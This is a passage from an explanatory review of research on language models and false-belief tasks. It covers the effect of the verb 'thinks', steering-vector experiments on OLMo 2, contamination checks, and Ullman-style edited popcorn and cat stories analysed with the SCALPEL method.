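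This is thin evidence about reasoning models. The group had only four models, two sizes each of OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, and the intervals are wide. The 1.09 loss could be as small as 0.24 or as large as 1.93. The test also did not let the models write out their steps, so the result may describe only how reasoning training affects a model's first guess.

Gains were also uneven across OLMo 2's training stages. Training on example answers, and then on pairs of better and worse answers, helped the smaller models somewhat with false-belief questions. In most cases it did little for true-belief questions, and the largest model became markedly worse at them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that this model has learned the general form of a false-belief story so well that it discounts details that don't fit.

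### When the effect appears

If the models learn the verb effect from ordinary text, it should appear during pretraining, when they are trained only to predict text. Rivière and colleagues looked for it in copies of OLMo 2 and an older model family, Pythia, saved at different points in pretraining. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the OLMo 2 models on four to five trillion.

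The Pythia models stayed around chance overall at every size, up to 12 billion parameters. So did the smallest OLMo 2 model, though it was trained on much more text. Only the 7-billion and 13-billion OLMo 2 models improved late in the main phase of pretraining, which suggests that a model needs both enough parameters and enough text to improve.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the sensitivity to the ending also emerged late in that phase. Accuracy on true-belief stories with "thinks" dropped suddenly, and at about the same time accuracy on false-belief stories with "goes to get" jumped. In both cases the model had started to name the start location more often, so a single shift in its preferences could have produced both changes, even though the first looks like a loss of understanding and the second like a gain. True-belief stories with "thinks" ought to be easy, since reporting the facts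 is enough, so a model that gets worse at them as it learns has picked up something that competes with the facts.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that the crossover emerged in pretraining. They tested 50 copies of each OLMo 2 model, saved at even intervals during training. They had first searched the training data for the test stories and ruled out prior exposure to them.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues report 54.2% accuracy for the 13-billion-parameter model on false-belief stories with the implicit ending. Rivière and colleagues found about the same for the final copy of the model, which they note scored slightly above chance. They also describe the model as systematically below chance, with an accuracy of 29.5%, but that figure is an average over copies saved throughout pretraining.

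Their scoring differed too, since only Kouwenhoven and colleagues corrected the probabilities to cover whole words. This could shift a few nearly even answers, but it is unlikely to explain a 25-point gap.

After pretraining, the developers of OLMo 2 trained it further to follow instructions. Rivière and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter model then did markedly better on the implicit false-belief stories, but its accuracy after "thinks" hardly changed. With that verb, it still did well on the false-belief stories and poorly on the true-belief ones. The researchers also found that "thinks" had a similar effect when the final sentence was about Marta, who moved the wine herself and so cannot be mistaken about where it is.

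### Adding and subtracting a "think" vector

The evidence so far covers only inputs and outputs, showing that the answer changes when the ending does. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also intervened inside a model, the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned OLMo 2, which they chose for its large gap between the two endings.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, the hidden state. The researchers tried to isolate the part of the hidden state that distinguishes a "thinks" ending from a "goes to get" ending, and then added it to, or removed it from, the model's processing of other stories. For the wine story, the procedure would run as follows:

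1. Set the wine story aside and take the other eleven scenarios.
2. Give the model each text with both endings, and record the hidden state at the final word, "the", in one layer.
3. Subtract the "goes to get" state from the "thinks" state. The differences from the eleven scenarios yield a single list of numbers, the "think" vector *v*.
4. Give the model the wine story. While it processes the text, replace the hidden state *h* in the chosen part of the network with *h* + λ*v*. With λ = 1 this adds the vector, and with λ = −1 it subtracts it.
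5. Compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy when nobody interferes.

Holding out the wine story keeps its particular answer out of the vector, which is built from the other eleven scenarios. If the story were included, the vector could contain information about garages and fridges. The researchers tried layers 8 to 16 and found the strongest effects in layers 10 to 12.

| Story and ending | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
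|---|---|---|
| Missed the move, "goes to get" | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell |
| Missed the move, "thinks" | Accuracy fell | Accuracy fell |
| Saw the move, "goes to get" | Accuracy fell | Accuracy rose |
| Saw the move, "thinks" | Little change | Accuracy rose |

Subtracting the vector lowered both false-belief scores and raised both true-belief scores, as it should if the vector carries a preference for the start location. Adding it gave mixed results. With "goes to get", the addition moved both scores as expected, making the model behave more as if it had read "thinks". With "thinks" already in the text, the addition hardly changed the true-belief score and lowered the false-belief score, which a stronger preference for the start location should have raised or left unchanged. Kouwenhoven and colleagues point out that the false-belief score was already near its maximum and that a redundant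 addition may disrupt the model.

The experiment goes beyond correlation because it changes only the model's internal state and keeps the story and its ending the same. It shows that something encoded at the end of the sentence can move the answer in either direction, and that this carries over to stories not used to construct it.

The name "think" vector is too narrow, because the two endings used in the subtraction, "thinks the keys are in the" and "goes to get the keys from the", differ in more than the verb. They also differ in the preposition, the grammar, and whether the sentence reports a state or an action, and the vector contains all of these differences. The steered model was also compared with an undisturbed one. Adding a random vector of the same size would help to show how much of each change comes from the vector's content and how much from the disturbance, which seems to matter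 in at least one of the eight cases. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest asking the steered model factual questions about the story to check that it can still follow the events.

### People lean the same way

The verb effect first appeared in the 2023 study, where GPT-3 gave the start location a higher probability after "thinks". That study was not designed to examine the verb, and its researchers did not pursue the finding. Trott and colleagues returned to it with the 41 open models, then asked whether people have the same tendency, since they already had people's answers to the same texts from the 2023 study.

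For people, "thinks" multiplied the odds of a start-location answer by about 2.8 (the coefficient for the ending is −1.02, with a standard error of 0.27). The models' median coefficient was −1.08 and their mean was −1.6, which puts the human value at the 49th percentile of the models. The human coefficient is also close in size to the 1.04 implied by the crossover in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' data, though the two regressions contain different terms and the close agreement may be luck.

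The knowledge state, by contrast, affected people's answers more than any model's. Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language could in principle account for the human response to the verb, but not for the human response to what a character saw. They suggest that this is because the hint in "thinks" is present wherever writers use the word, so a learner can pick it up from many sentences, while tracking David's access to the wine requires representing this particular situation, with its people and events, which may be harder to learn from text.

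It is unclear whether the verb effect should count as a shortcut, since people show it too. Knowing that "thinks" hints at a mistake is part of knowing English, and a reader who ignored such hints would be a worse reader. The true-belief text with "thinks" is also slightly strange. The narrator says that David watched Marta move the wine, then that he "thinks" it is somewhere, where "knows" would be natural. A cooperative reader might look for a reason, perhaps that David has forgotten or that the story is about to take a turn. On this view, some of the models' wrong answers are reasonable responses to an odd sentence, and the test is partly at fault.

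That defence works better for people than for the 13-billion OLMo 2 model. People get about 82% of the true-belief stories right. Applying the 1.02 coefficient for "thinks" around that level gives about 73% correct with "thinks" and 88% with "goes to get", though this is a rough calculation, not a reported result. The model gets 19% right with "thinks" and 90% with "goes to get". The hint slightly weakens the conclusion people draw from what David saw, but it usually reverses the model's answer, even though the text states outright that David watched the move and that statement should outweigh a weak implication.

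The same linguistic knowledge can contribute to good reading or act as a shortcut, depending on how much other evidence it outweighs. It is a shortcut if the reader follows a rule of naming the outdated location whenever "thinks" appears, instead of treating the verb as one clue among several. OLMo 2 13B comes close to following this rule, and the 32-billion-parameter version follows it less closely.

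Even where the preference is legitimate, it complicates the scoring, because a false-belief question that contains "thinks" gives away part of its answer, to people and models alike. Rivière and colleagues regard the implicit false-belief stories as the best test of whether a model can reason about beliefs, since the verb doesn't help there. The verb also can't explain GPT-4's earlier success on Kosinski's cat and popcorn stories, because neither story uses "thinks" in the sentence that the model has to complete.

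### What two endings cannot separate

All of these comparisons set "thinks" against an action, so they cannot show which of the two shifts the answer. The action may not be neutral. "David goes to get the wine from the" suggests, if anything, that he will get the wine, which he can only do from where it is, so this wording would favour the end location. The results for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model look more like this. It named the start location in 2 of 96 texts after "goes to get" and in 42 of 96, much closer to an even split, after "thinks". In the 13-billion-parameter model, the strong preference for the start location after "thinks" is easier to attribute to "thinks" itself.

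The prepositions may matter as well. In one version of the wine story, David "stores the wine in the garage and grabs a drink from the fridge". A model inclined to repeat phrases would complete "the wine is in the" with "garage" and "get the wine from the" with "fridge", even if the verbs had no effect. Those completions match the observed effect exactly. In the story of Ed's keys, though, the keys move "from the hall to the study", so repeating the phrase after "from the" would favor the hall, where the keys started, and work against the effect. Repetition probably can't explain the whole pattern, but it could strengthen it in some of the twelve scenarios and weaken it in others.

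Changing a single word would solve most of these problems. The true-belief story could end with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David knows the wine is in the". A model that tracks beliefs should output "fridge" both times. If the anti-presupposition account is right, a model that outputs "garage" after "thinks" should switch to "fridge" after "knows". If it still output "garage", the cause would have to be something else, such as the form "David verbs that" or a strong association between this kind of story and the first hiding place.

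The false-belief version is less suitable for this test because "David knows the wine is in the" has no good completion when the wine is not where David thinks it is. Kouwenhoven and colleagues recommend adding "believe" and "assume", which would show whether other non-factive verbs have the same effect, while "know" would test the explanation for that effect.

The studies are also not fully independent, because Kouwenhoven, Trott, Rivière and their colleagues all used the same 192 texts, based on twelve scenarios. The human answers come from those texts too. If the wording of these stories exaggerates the effect, it does so in every study. Rivière and colleagues acknowledge that another version of the false-belief task might produce a different pattern. The studies also tested only open-weight models, mostly with 70 billion parameters or fewer, by having them complete a sentence. It is an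 open question whether the strongest closed models of 2026 show the same shift, particularly when they can write out their reasoning first.

### "I believe" is harder than "Mary believes"

A different kind of question shows that the verb alone does not determine how models treat a belief. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested models on KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge. In some of these, a user states a belief and asks the model to confirm that they hold it. The correct answer is yes even if the belief is false, because the user has just said what they believe and the model doesn't have to infer it from a story.

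Models confirmed false first-person beliefs, introduced with phrases such as "I believe that", only 54.4% of the time, compared with about 80.7% for false third-person beliefs. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Nature Asia's press release on the published version of the study, reports results for 24 models. Those released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o, were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, while older models were 38.6% less likely. With third-person beliefs, the newer models lost only 1.6% in accuracy when the belief was false, compared with 15.5% for the older ones. The models tended to correct the user's facts instead of acknowledging the belief.

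This is nearly the opposite of the verb effect. In the wine story, "thinks" makes a model more likely to disregard the facts and attribute a mistake the character may not have made, whereas in KaBLE the facts make it less likely to acknowledge a false belief the user has plainly stated. A simple rule that whatever follows "believe" is probably false would make false beliefs easy to accept in both the first and third person, so it can't explain why "I believe" causes so much more trouble than "Mary believes".

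Part of the reason may be that the first person changes what the verb conveys. People often say "I think it's in the garage" as a cautious statement about where something is, and a helpful listener who knows better will correct them. Developers train assistants to give that kind of help, and a model may also correct the user when a question asks only what the user believes. KaBLE doesn't test this explanation, and its questions are too unlike the wine story for a direct comparison of scores. But any account of how models use "think" and "believe" will have to include whose belief it is and how the model interprets the question's purpose.

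## Familiar plots: stories edited so that the usual answer is wrong

Psychologists have written about Sally and Anne since 1985, so the training data of a model trained on a large part of the web almost certainly includes their story many times. The model may therefore predict the usual ending before it reaches the word "thinks". That prediction is correct whenever the story follows the usual plot. To remove this advantage, researchers edit a story so that the character is no longer mistaken, but keep most of the familiar wording.

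### Remembering a story, knowing the plot, expecting details to matter

People who put a model's success down to familiarity may mean any of three things, and these lead to different predictions about new stories.

A memorised item is a test story whose wording the model saw in training and can recall. Memorising a story helps only with that story or a close copy, so new names, objects and phrasing should remove the advantage. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about older tests, which GPT-4 had probably seen in training, and notes that Kosinski had his forty stories newly written to avoid the problem.

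A learned plot is more general than a memorized story. In the usual plot, someone puts an object away and leaves, somebody else moves it, and the first person looks in the old place. A model that has learned this pattern can complete a new story with any names and objects, so testing it on newly written stories doesn't rule out this shortcut. A model that relies on the pattern should answer incorrectly when an edit lets the character find out about the move.

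By convention, writers mention a detail because it will matter. If we read that a bag of popcorn has a label reading "chocolate", we expect the label to fool somebody. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, give two reasons why models might also favor this outcome. People rarely write down the obvious, so a model trained on their writing may favor surprising continuations over obvious ones, such as Sam seeing popcorn and believing it is popcorn. Models trained to follow instructions may also respond as if the user included every detail for a reason.

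| New story | Memorised item | Learned plot | Narrative convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same events, with new names, objects and phrasing | No help | Right answer | Right answer |
| Familiar wording, but the character now knows the facts | Old answer, if the wording is close enough to trigger the memory | Old answer | Old answer, unless the new detail seems to matter more |
| Unfamiliar plot with a misleading detail that the character can ignore | No help | No help | Wrong answer |

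In an example of the last row, a woman walks past a stopped clock just after checking the time on her phone. Most edited stories belong in the middle row, where all three kinds of familiarity can produce the same mistake. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) treats failures on altered Sally-Anne stories as a sign that the test had contaminated the models' training data. That may be so, but a model that had learned the plot from other stories could make the same mistakes without having seen the test item.

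The convention is also the hardest of the three to get a definite prediction from, because it applies to the edit as well. A writer who mentions that a bag is transparent presumably means that detail to matter, perhaps more than the label. The convention therefore predicts a wrong answer only if there is some further reason why the label should matter more.

### What a search of the training data can rule out

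The argument that Kosinski's stories were new to the models is based on dates. OLMo's developers publish its training text, so researchers can check it for test stories. Kouwenhoven and colleagues looked for the 192 texts of the wine-story set, but they did not search all of the training text word for word.

For the pretraining data, they first set aside sources they thought unlikely to contain the stories, such as mathematics pages, Wikipedia, computer code and academic papers. Most of the remaining data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched its index for the stories' known addresses and found seven hits, but none of the saved pages contained the stories because the crawler had not run the code that displays them. Another source, a mixture of datasets called FLAN, dates mostly from 2021, before the stories existed. A later edition of FLAN is also part of the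 data for the stage after pretraining, so they dealt with it there.

That later data is much smaller, with about 437,000 samples for OLMo 2 and 3 million for OLMo 3, after they again left out unlikely sources. They did search this data word for word for the full text of each story and several of its questions. The search took about 45 minutes and found no match.

This makes it very unlikely that the models were trained on these stories as chat examples. The evidence is weaker for pretraining, since a copy could be at an address nobody checked. Leaving out academic papers also seems risky, because papers about such tests often print a sample story. A search for exact text misses paraphrases and copies with a changed name.

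A model could also benefit from text that it cannot recite word for word. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) illustrates this with exam questions, which are very different from false-belief stories. It tested six models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and most of them lost accuracy as the wording moved away from the published questions. When the researchers hid one of the wrong options and asked the models to supply it, DeepSeek-R1 produced a partial match 76.6% of the time, though it had no exact matches on a related test.

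Even a perfect search for the 192 texts could not rule out that a model had learned the plot from other stories. Kouwenhoven and colleagues accept this. They note that their stories closely resemble Sally and Anne's, and suggest pretraining a model on text with all the standard false-belief stories removed. That test would be direct but expensive, and whoever ran it would have to decide how much of ordinary fiction counts as a false-belief story.

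Outsiders can't search the training data of closed models, so Shapira and colleagues checked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 indirectly. They used SocialIQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations that has a public part and a secret part. A model that had trained on the public questions should do better on those. The researchers compared scores on eleven samples of 100 questions from each part, found no significant difference, and called the result inconclusive.

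Seeing test questions in training doesn't guarantee success on them. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training included test data from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. One BIG-bench task asks what follows from sentences such as "John thinks that Ann knows that there is milk in the kitchen". GPT-4 got 43% of these right, whereas always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%. It is unclear whether this task was in the training data, but if it was, the exposure did not help much.

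### The popcorn story with a reason to ignore the label

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, edited the popcorn-bag and cat stories from the first version of Kosinski's study, each in four ways. He tested GPT-3.5, which had passed both original stories and is apparently the model listed as GPT-3-davinci-003 in Kosinski's later results. OpenAI has long since replaced it, so the numbers below are for an outdated model.

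The popcorn story is followed by two prompts whose completions depend on Sam's belief. The first, "She believes that the bag is full of", is directly about that belief. The second is "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating". To complete it, the model has to infer that Sam is delighted because she loves the snack she thinks she has found. The table gives the probabilities of "popcorn" and "chocolate", in percent.

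| Edit | Cue that stays | What Sam should believe is in the bag | "She believes": popcorn / chocolate | "She loves eating": popcorn / chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | | Chocolate | 0 / 99 | 14 / 82 |
| The bag is transparent | Sam reads the "chocolate" label | Popcorn | 0 / 95 | 58 / 36 |
| Sam cannot read | Sam looks at the label | Nothing in particular | 0 / 98 | 15 / 78 |
| A friend has told her it holds popcorn, and she believes the friend | Sam reads the label | Popcorn | 2 / 97 | 13 / 81 |
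| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam reads the label at the end | Popcorn | 10 / 87 | 35 / 63 |

On the direct completion, none of the edits raised "popcorn" above 10%. The transparent bag is the most informative failure because a preference for the more frequent or more recent word can't explain it. That version mentions each snack twice and popcorn last, yet the model chose "chocolate".

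Ullman first reported that the transparent bag also produced "chocolate" in the second completion, but he later corrected this. His prompt had a double space before "Sam finds the bag", and with that spacing the model gives "chocolate" 53%. With a single space, it favours "popcorn", the right answer, 58% to 36%.

GPT-3.5 passed the transparent-bag version on one completion and failed it on the other. A meaningless extra space was enough to reverse the pass, so neither result is strong evidence by itself. The size of the shift in probabilities is more informative. In the original story, the model gave "chocolate" almost six times the probability of "popcorn". With the transparent bag, that ratio fell to about 0.6, so the transparency clearly had some influence. When Sam wrote the label herself, the ratio for the same completion fell only to 1.8. The friend's testimony and Sam's inability to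 read had hardly any effect.

Two of the edits have less clear answers than they seem to. If Sam cannot read and cannot see into the bag, she has no grounds for believing that it contains popcorn. Ullman allows for this by asking only that the model not attribute to her a belief in chocolate. But a test that compares the probabilities of two words will usually favor one, even though neither is right here. A model that spread its probability over "food" or "something" would be more sensible than one that answered "popcorn". GPT-3.5 instead gave "chocolate" 98%, which is still clearly a mistake.

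In the story where Sam writes the label, the rewording means that the two words no longer occur equally often. "Popcorn" occurs once, in the first sentence, and "chocolate" twice, the second time in the last sentence. The kind of answer prior that misleads weaker models could therefore contribute to the error. Ullman also found more generally that the label's effect on the answer depended heavily on when the character read it, and was strong if she read it at the end of the story.

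### The cat story with a way to find out

In the cat story, John puts the cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. The original version ends with "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away." GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a 98% probability both after "John thinks that the cat is in the" and after "John will look for the cat in the". The first edit replaces the basket with a glass chest.

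| Edit | Cue that stays | Where the character should expect the cat | "thinks": old place / new place | "will look for": old place / new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | | Basket | 98 / – | 98 / – |
| Both containers are transparent | John was away and doesn't know what happened | Box, where he can see it | 94 / 0 | 90 / 2 |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | The same | Box, where he can see it | 97 / 0 | 74 / 25 |
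| Mark phones to announce the move, and John believes him | The same | Box | 97 / 0 | 94 / 3 |
| The question is about Mark | Both men were away and don't know what happened | Box, where he put it | 99 / 1 | 54 / 43 |

For John, a strong cue remains. The first three edits all keep the sentence about what he doesn't know, immediately before the question. With transparent containers, that sentence is literally true, since John can see where the cat is without knowing how it got there. After the phone call, it is harder to interpret. John knows what Mark planned, so it may mean that he doesn't know whether Mark went through with it. The box is still his best guess, but the wording counts against it.

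Ullman tried variations to see whether the model needed a more obvious hint. It still made mistakes when John looked carefully around the room with the transparent containers in it, when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail stuck out of the box, and when John himself phoned to ask Mark to move the cat and Mark agreed. Ullman grants that the mistakes the model made when "on" replaced "in" might come from how it represents the scene and not from how it treats beliefs.

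In all four edits, the old place gets a higher probability after "thinks" than after "will look for". The gap is small for the transparent containers and the phone call, 23 points for "on", and 45 points for the question about Mark. The verb has an effect in the same direction in the open models, and here too the correct answer is the new location, so "thinks" makes the wrong answer more likely. Four pairs of numbers from one story can't establish the effect, but they suggest that some of Ullman's most lopsided results are partly due to the verb, not just the plot.

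The question about Mark was meant to be the simplest edit, since it doesn't involve glass or phone calls. Ullman reasoned that a model following the pattern of people looking where the object isn't would give the same answer for both men. But to bring Mark back into the room, he also changed the last sentence to "They don't know what happened in the room when they were away."

A careful reader can make this consistent. Mark moved the cat before he left, so he is unaware only of what happened afterward and should still expect the cat to be in the box. But the move is the only event in the story that anybody might not know about, so the sentence can easily suggest that neither man knows of it. A reader might conclude that Mark has forgotten or that the writer made a mistake. That confusion could explain the near-even split on "will look for". The 99% on "thinks" is harder to explain this way,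 but this edit is still the weakest of the eight as evidence for a learned plot.

Rivière and colleagues later tested the same idea with better controls, by asking about Marta, who moved the wine herself. Only the name in the last sentence changes, and nothing in the texts suggests that she doesn't know where the wine is. When asked about Marta, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model still leaned more towards the garage if David had missed the move than if he had watched it.

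David's ignorance affected an answer about Marta. Neither a model that tracked each person's beliefs nor one that always named the first location would show this effect. We would expect it from a model that had learned a plot in which someone misses a move, and that gave the old location whenever a story matched this plot, no matter whom the question mentioned. Alternatively, the model may register that somebody is mistaken but lose track of who.

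Ullman doesn't claim to have measured how often such edits make models fail. He says he tried more cases than he reports, and his eight examples from two stories can only show that failures exist. He argues that such failures should count for more than a good average, but it would take many more stories to find out whether they are typical.

### How often the edits work

Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's edits to all forty stories from the first version of Kosinski's study, wherever an edit made sense. They also added true-belief versions of the contents stories, in which the label is correct and the other snack or drink appears only incidentally. For example, Mark comes in looking for wine and finds a bottle of beer labeled "beer". One author wrote each new version and another checked it. The resulting set, Adv-CSFB, has 183 examples, 110 with unexpected contents and 73 with unexpected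 transfers.

They gave each model the story and a choice of answers, preceded by one worked example from ToMi. The scores below are averages over the two belief questions for each story. The "GPT-3.5" in this study is the March 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT, and not the one that Ullman tested. The transfer stories gave these results, in percent correct:

| Version of the transfer story | GPT-3 davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
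|---|---|---|
| Original false belief | Lower than GPT-4 | 97.5 |
| Someone tells the character about the move | Lower than GPT-4 | 83.3 |
| The question is about the other person | 93.8 | 68.8 |
| "On" in place of "in" | 71.4 | 0 |
| Transparent containers | 66.7 | 0 |

GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the original stories but got nothing right when the character could see the object. A confused model guessing between two answers would score about 50%. GPT-4 instead chose the old location every time, as it would if it were following a learned plot.

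In all four edited versions, the right answer is the object's real location, so a model that tends to report that location does well on them and badly on the original stories. The older model, davinci-002, may therefore have scored higher (71.4%) than GPT-4 because it knew the plot less well, rather than because it understood more.

GPT-4 correctly handled one edit that the model Ullman tested had failed, in which somebody tells the character about the move. A model following a fixed plot would have given the usual answer despite the message, so GPT-4 was using at least some information about what the character had learned. A sentence that reports what someone told John is perhaps easier to use than a description of a glass box, because the reader has to infer that John can see through the box.

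These percentages come from few stories. If 20 of the 73 transfer examples are Kosinski's originals, each edit has about 13 stories on average, and one story changes a score by seven or eight percentage points. Three or four stories could account for the fall from 93.8% to 68.8%, but a few odd stories can't explain two scores of zero. The worked example may also have contributed, since ToMi consists of unexpected-transfer stories and could have biased the models toward the usual plot.

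The clearest figure for the contents stories comes from Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024). *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each scored 18.8% in Shapira and colleagues' test when the container was transparent. Shapira and colleagues inconsistently list transparent containers both among the edits on which newer models had improved and among those on which they had declined, and the 18.8% scores fit a decline.

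The result also held up when the models were asked repeatedly. Shapira and colleagues had used a setting that makes a model return its most probable answer, so asking again could tell them little about how firm that answer was. Pi and colleagues let the answers vary and gave the models each of 14 stories 20 times. GPT-3.5 was right 22% of the time and GPT-4 20%. Their printed example ends with "She loves eating", the completion on which Ullman's transparent bag had not misled the model. Across more stories, models usually followed the label on that completion too, at least for these two models and with the answers listed as options.

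Pi and colleagues attribute much of the failure to not inferring what a person who looks at a transparent container will recognise. By the time they ran their follow-up experiments, OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 they had used. Later reasoning models do well on the Sally and Anne story and on modified versions of it, but *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) cautions that the versions share a structure the models may recognise.

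### Fifteen models on six tasks

Shapira and colleagues gave 15 models six tasks, including the edited stories, to see whether any model did well on all of them. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Task | Best of the 15 models | GPT-4 | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle COPA: why moving shapes behave as they do | 96 | 94 | 52 |
| SocialIQa: motives and reactions in everyday life | 86 | 79 | 36 |
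| ToMi: computer-generated transfer stories | 81 | 70 | 56 |
| Epistemic reasoning: what follows from "thinks" and "knows" | 63 | 43 | 63 |
| Adv-CSFB: Kosinski's stories with edits | 79 | 75 | 32 |
| Faux pas: noticing a tactless remark | 74 | 74 | 55 |

No model did well on all six. GPT-4's overall score of 75% on the edited stories hides its scores of zero on two kinds of edit, because the total also includes questions about the facts and the unedited false-belief stories. On the faux pas stories, GPT-4 answered all the questions about a story correctly 27% of the time, slightly less than the 30% it would have scored by always giving the most common answers.

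The results on ToMi showed the opposite pattern to those on the edited stories. GPT-3.5 got 70% of the ToMi questions right overall but only 46% of those about false beliefs. If it had applied the learned plot whenever someone left and an object moved, the false-belief questions should have been among those it answered best. But ToMi's stories are choppy, with people going in and out of rooms and sentences that have nothing to do with the object. Perhaps the plot helps a model only when the story is told in roughly the usual way.

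Shapira and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from thirty ToMi stories that they rewrote as sentence completions to match Kosinski's format. Davinci-003 scored 87% on Kosinski's original stories and 21% on these, even with questions about what one character thinks another will do excluded. They suggest that the model recognised Sally and Anne's story in Kosinski's items. The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because the 21% appears to be a bundle score. The model averaged about 62% on questions about a single character's belief. It made almost no mistakes about where the object was at the beginning and end, so it was following the events.

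One exchange with ChatGPT shows how a model might answer if it had learned the usual plot. Natalie and Michal are in the same room. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B. Nobody leaves. Asked where Natalie will look, ChatGPT chose box A "Since Natalie did not witness Michal moving the ring to box B". The story never states that Natalie was watching, so one could just about defend the choice of box. But ChatGPT justified it with a detail from the usual version of the story that is missing from this one.

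## Why models fail the edited stories: plot matching or a missing inference

A wrong answer to an edited story doesn't by itself show whether a model matched a familiar plot or missed an inference. Suppose Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam", and a model answers "jam" when asked what she expects inside. The model may be following the usual plot, in which a label misleads somebody. It could also be tracking Anna's beliefs but failing to infer that she can see the ice cream. Without that inference, the label appears to be her only source of information, so she ought to believe it.

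### Four explanations of one mistake

If the model is matching plots, adding details about what Anna can see should barely change its answer, because the story still looks like one about a misleading label.

If the model is missing an inference, the right detail should change its answer a lot. To get from the word "transparent" to Anna's belief, a reader has to supply several steps that the story leaves out:

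1. People can see what is inside a transparent container.
2. Anna looks at the container when she reads its label.
3. She recognises what she sees as ice cream.
4. So she believes that the container holds ice cream, whatever the label says.

A model that misses one of these steps should improve when the story states it.

A model may also fail because a test always requires more than the ability it is meant to measure. This explanation comes from Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank's 2024 paper *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Pi and colleagues apply it to the edited stories, where a clear container means that a question about belief also requires some physical reasoning. The explanation overlaps with the missing inference, but the extra requirements can also come from the form of the question rather than the events in the story.

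The story may also be odd. Anna reads the label, and in the next sentence she is delighted to have found the container. In ordinary writing, that order suggests that the label delighted her. If she could see the ice cream all along, it is unclear why the writer mentions her reading it.

These explanations can all be partly true of the same model. It might strongly favor the usual plot and make the perceptual inference too weakly to overcome that bias.

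### Adding one inference at a time

Pi and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with a method they call SCALPEL, short for "Selective Comparison of Adversarial Linguistic Prompts to Explain Lacunae". They take a story that a model gets wrong, list the inferences that the story leaves to the reader, and add them to the text one at a time. If the model's answers improve after only one of these additions, that inference is a good candidate for what the model was missing.

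They started from the fourteen transparent-container stories that end with "She loves eating" and a choice of two foods, so guessing would be right half the time. They swapped the food inside and the food on the label, in case one suited the container better. Each percentage below is based on 280 answers. The models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023.

| Wording | What it tells the model | GPT-3.5, % right | GPT-4, % right |
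|---|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | | 22.14 | 20.36 |
| It is "see-through" | The same, in plainer words | 18.57 | 20.00 |
| It is transparent, and anyone can see inside | The contents are visible | 18.92 | 20.36 |
| She looks carefully at it, then reads the label | She looks at the container | 32.86 | 36.07 |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | The same, in the other order | 37.14 | 40.36 |
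| She reads, looks, and "recognizes what is inside" | She identifies the contents | 54.28 | 89.64 |
| She reads, looks, and "recognizes what it says" | Control | not tested | 27.14 |
| She reads, looks, and "visualizes what is inside" | Control | not tested | 55.71 |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. Saying that Anna looks at the container roughly doubled GPT-4's score, but left it below chance. The order of looking and reading hardly mattered, so the gain can't come just from the container being mentioned last. The score rose much more when the story also said that she recognised the contents.

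In that jump, GPT-4 improved on nearly all of the stories, and by a measure similar to Kosinski's it solved 11 of the 14. Before the researchers added anything, it apparently got one story right every time, which would mean it averaged only about 14% on the other thirteen.

Pi and colleagues conclude from the jump that recognition is the step GPT-4 often misses. *Understanding Large Language Models* goes further and presents the result as evidence that the errors come from the models' picture of the world rather than from a failure to represent beliefs. It suggests that a model trained only on language has never seen a transparent bag, so it has difficulty inferring that a person can see into one.

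The table doesn't fit that suggestion very well. If GPT-4 lacked the knowledge that people can see into clear containers, telling it that anyone could see inside should have helped, but its score stayed at 20.36%. Pi and colleagues caution that the models may still understand the word "transparent" imperfectly. The gains, however, came from sentences about what Anna herself did and recognised. Pi and colleagues regard inferring such facts as arguably a crucial part of theory of mind.

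### Does the extra sentence give away the belief?

If Anna recognises what is in the container, and ice cream is in the container, then she knows that it holds ice cream. The sentence establishes this without using the words "ice cream", so the model no longer has to work out her belief from what she could see. It still has to connect "what is inside" with the food named at the start, disregard the label, and infer that she is delighted because she loves ice cream.

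That was the part of the task where tracking beliefs and following the usual plot could lead to different answers. So the 89.64% shows that GPT-4 can use a belief once the story has practically stated it, but not that GPT-4 would have tracked Anna's belief unaided if it had only known some minor fact about containers. The version in which she merely looks is the best evidence on that question, because it gives her access to the contents without saying what she makes of them. GPT-4 got that version wrong about 60% of the time.

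Pi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. To test whether any mention of Anna's mind would have helped, they replaced "recognizes" with "visualizes". GPT-4's score fell to 55.71%, which suggests that the particular meaning of "recognizes" matters. But about half of the total gain remained, even though Anna could read "jam" and visualize jam that isn't there. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the phrase "what is inside", which directs the model to the contents regardless of the verb.

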